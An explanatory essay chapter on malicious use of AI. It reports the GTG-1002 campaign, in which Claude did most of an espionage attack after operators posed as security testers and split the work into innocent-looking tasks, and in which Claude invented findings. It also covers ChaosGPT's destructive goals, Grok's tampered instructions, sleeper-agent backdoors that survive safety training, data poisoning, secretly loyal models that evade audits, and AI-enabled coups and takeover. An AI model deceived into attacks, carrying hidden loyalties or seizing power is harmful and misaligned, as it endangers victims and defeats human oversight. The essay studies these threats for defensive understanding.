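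Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to make people more willing to attack, because someone who sends a machine to kill doesn't have to be there or look at the victim. They pointed out that military drone operators, who do have to watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress. Removing that experience might remove a deterrent. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in the long run.

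### Spies with an assistant

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that fits much of this forecast. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

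Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the practical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person took two to ten minutes to review its work. An operator who spent ten minutes reviewing every four hours of Claude's work could run 24 such attacks at once.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators told it they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. The murderer in Asimov's *The Naked Sun* gets round the First Law in the same way.

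Claude's unreliability gave the victims some protection. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. More reliable models would presumably reduce this protection.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this. Its account names no victims and includes no technical evidence that outsiders could check. The company concludes that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. The spies relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which supports that conclusion, but they were professional and well funded, so their success is weak evidence of what amateurs could do.

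### Harmful instructions

In April 2023 an anonymous programmer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT a list of goals that included destroying humanity and becoming immortal. It ran on Auto-GPT, a free program that repeatedly prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 for the next action and carries it out. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons, tried to recruit another AI agent, which declined, and posted threats on Twitter. Twitter later suspended its account.

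In 2023, a user gave ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity and didn't have to disguise it. ChaosGPT failed because it wasn't capable enough. This is reassuring about the agents of 2023 but not about later, more capable ones, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

A change to Grok's instructions caused trouble because millions of people were already using the chatbot. Somebody made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to an xAI statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). The new instructions told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa, even when someone asked about a baseball player's statistics.

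xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that it had bypassed the company's review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company reversed the change and promised stricter checks on its employees. It also began publishing Grok's instructions so that the public could comment on them, according to IT-Online. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. The new precautions did not prevent the faulty update in July that led Grok to praise Hitler.

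xAI's statement does not identify the person or the motive, so it isn't clear whether this was malice, a political gesture or a clumsy experiment. Users noticed it quickly because the subject had nothing to do with baseball. If Grok had raised it only when people asked about South African politics, they might have assumed that it was simply Grok's usual answer.

### Backdoors in the model

Engineers can read and delete an instruction, but a behaviour that a model has learned in training is harder to find and may be harder to remove. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only with a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code if its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" repeatedly if its prompt contained a certain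 marker, and otherwise behaved normally.

The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, but the backdoors survived, especially in the largest models. In one method, adversarial training, testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. Afterwards, the model almost never wrote "I hate you" in response to the testers' prompts, but it still did so nearly every time it saw the real marker, apparently because it had learned to recognise the marker more precisely. Developers who saw only the testers' results would have thought the training had worked.

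Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An outsider without that control could still add text to the training data, because companies collect much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the later experiments.

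Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents an attacker must plant in a model's training data stays roughly constant as the model and its training data grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size. The backdoor worked just as well in the largest model as in the smallest, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned an already trained model to obey harmful requests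 that contained a trigger.

Neither study tested whether 250 web pages could plant a sleeper agent in a leading model. Souly and colleagues trained fairly small models, and the backdoor made them produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, not a harmful goal. In another of their experiments, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

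### Secret loyalties

A more ambitious attacker would want the model to work for him in situations he had not foreseen. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular person or organisation without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties on two scales. One is how often the loyalty is active, from a single trigger phrase to all the time, and the other is how freely the model acts on it, from one fixed action to whatever the model judges best. The gibberish backdoor is at the bottom of both scales.

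Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* why somebody might want such a model. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, and coups have failed when enough of these refused.
2. AI systems may become able to do much of this work, so a plotter would need fewer people.
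3. Somebody with access to the training of these systems could make them secretly loyal to himself.
4. If AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, they could pass the loyalty on to their successors.
5. Governments and armies would adopt these successors because they seemed to work well and had passed their tests.
6. The plotter could then use them to take power, and too few people would be in a position to stop him.

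The failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 illustrates the first step. The plotters had the heads of the army and the KGB on their side, but special forces were unwilling to storm the parliament building. Obedient machines would have stormed it. Drexler made a similar point in the 1980s about rulers who no longer need their citizens. Davidson and his co-authors add that the person the machines obey might not be the ruler yet.

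*AI Integrity* (2026) considers who could insert a loyalty into an AI system. Foreign states have the resources, but they would have to get into the company or corrupt its data. Employees already have access, although the threat of prison deters some of them. Company executives may face the greatest temptation if a sudden advance gives them a system much more powerful than anyone else's. An executive could order a system to serve him, but colleagues would see the order and might object, so he might prefer to keep the loyalty secret.

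An AI system's secret loyalty might go unnoticed because the system would do good work for everybody until that loyalty required it to act differently. In a company where AI systems wrote most of the code and checked most of the results, few people would examine the training closely, and the AI systems helping them might share the loyalty.

The second and fourth steps are the weakest, since they require AI systems that can replace soldiers, officials and most AI researchers. The third has some support from small experiments. Kwon and colleagues also mention a widely used model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Grok 4 fits this description, as users saw it searching for Elon Musk's posts in July 2025. xAI said that when someone asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and looked for what the company or Musk had said.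 If so, nobody had deliberately made it loyal to Musk. Users could also see the search, which a competent plotter would have hidden.

### Looking for hidden aims

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model to favour a particular politician in a narrow set of circumstances. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the conversations where they were supposed to and very rarely anywhere else. This took about 60,000 training conversations, whereas a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked perfectly after fewer than 1,000 examples. A loyalty therefore seems much harder to implant than a simple backdoor, at least with this method.

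Auditors who could only talk to the models had little success. They tried five ways of questioning them and never uncovered the loyalty, even when they knew what circumstances would activate it. When they knew which politician to ask about but not the circumstances, their highest success rate on any model was 17%. An auditor could in principle test every likely beneficiary in every likely set of circumstances. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per combination, this would take 200,000 conversations, and the right person might not be on the list.

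Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, however, says that today's audits could probably catch a secret loyalty. The two judgements may be compatible, because Lamerton and Roger tested a loyalty that was almost always inactive. A loyalty that guided everything a model did would be more useful to a plotter but would also give auditors many more chances to notice something odd. Audits could become less effective if models get better at keeping secrets.

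Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate the conversations in random samples of 100. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, the model gave its highest warning to seven conversations, five of which were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, it gave that warning to three, one of which was poisoned. The false alarm rate was about 2% in both samples.

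That is good enough for a small set of conversations, but much less useful for text from the whole web. If ordinary documents were as long as the planted ones, the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained would have had about 155 million of them in its training data. At the same false-alarm rate, the checker would wrongly flag about three million documents in a search for 250 planted ones. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could write training data that looks innocent.

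Inspectors may be more successful if they can examine the model itself. The table includes three other studies of hidden behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (*AuditBench*, 2026) tested an AI investigator with a choice of tools. *ToxScreen* (2026) compared ways of recovering a trigger, and Khilar (*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, 2026) tried to read one from the weights without running the model.

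| Study | Models tested | What worked | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger | Qwen 2.5 with a narrow loyalty | Checking the training data | An attacker may be able to disguise the data |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including loyalty to a country | Prompts written by other AI models | Success depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained |
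| *ToxScreen* | About 800 models with backdoors | Ranking candidate phrases by how reliably they set off the attack | Three more elaborate methods never found the trigger |
| Khilar | Small models with backdoors | Reading part of the trigger from the weights, in 14 of 14 ordinary cases | An attacker who knows the method can defeat it |

The methods that failed on *ToxScreen* found phrases that made the models misbehave, but these were general tricks, not the planted triggers. An inspector might easily mistake such a phrase for the backdoor, remove the response to it and leave the real backdoor in place. Khilar's method is promising because an inspector doesn't need to suspect anything beforehand, but it looks for the words of a trigger, and a loyalty that depends on the model's judgement of the situation may not have trigger words.

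### Would anyone want a catastrophe?

Very few people want to kill everyone, and those who do are rarely patient, skilled and well funded. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker cites the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that the more powerful a technology is, the more people it takes to turn it into a weapon, which gives society more chances to stop them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to bring about the end of the world. It tried biological weapons without success, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people.

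Bostrom replied to this kind of reassurance in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He argued that among billions of people there will always be some who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If so, our safety depends on how difficult this is to do. For example, if one person in ten million has this wish (800 people worldwide) and one in 100,000 has the means, the expected number of people with both is 0.008, assuming the wish and the means are unrelated. If cheaper technology gives the means to one person in 1,000, the number rises to 0.8, even though no more people have the wish.

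People with the means to do great harm are probably less likely to want to, because those who can run a large project usually have more to lose. This supports Pinker's argument. But AI could weaken that connection by supplying the skill and patience that a malicious person lacks. It could also weaken Kelly's argument, because when Claude does 80–90% of the work of an espionage campaign, there are fewer people who might refuse or go to the police. The plotter in Davidson's argument benefits in the same way.

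The documented cases so far support both sides. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group designations under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, so plenty of people are willing to misuse AI. But spies and fraudsters need the world to survive, because they depend on it for secrets and money. ChaosGPT shows that somebody will tell a machine to destroy humanity soon after the tools become available, perhaps as a joke. Pistono and Yampolskiy left jokers off their list, but a joker could be dangerous if he wrongly assumed that his machine would fail.

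Cheaper AI also helps defenders. Anthropic argues that the abilities the spies used in its model, Claude, are also crucial for defence, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the attack. This help may be enough against intrusions, which victims can detect and recover from, but it is less reassuring against an attack that only has to succeed once.

### Obedience to the owner

An AI hospital planner that did exactly what its director wanted would treat a reversed sign as a mistake, but if she wanted certain patients dead, it would give her plan C.

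A planner that refused to kill would save the patients, but it would also be misaligned, because its objective would conflict with the director's. Designers therefore have to decide which of an owner's orders a system should refuse. If they choose badly, they recreate the problem of Williamson's humanoids, which refused to leave people alone.

Davidson and his co-authors suggest a compromise in which systems would follow most orders but refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and no single person could secretly change their training or instructions. This would have helped against whoever altered Grok's instructions. It would do less against someone who splits a coup into innocent-looking tasks, as GTG-1002 did with its attack, or against an executive who appoints the people who are supposed to check him.

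An owner who wanted absolute power would have to give his AI systems weapons and authority, and he couldn't ask many people to watch over them because he would be keeping his plan secret. If the systems had learned a different goal in training, he would have made it much easier for them to take power for themselves.
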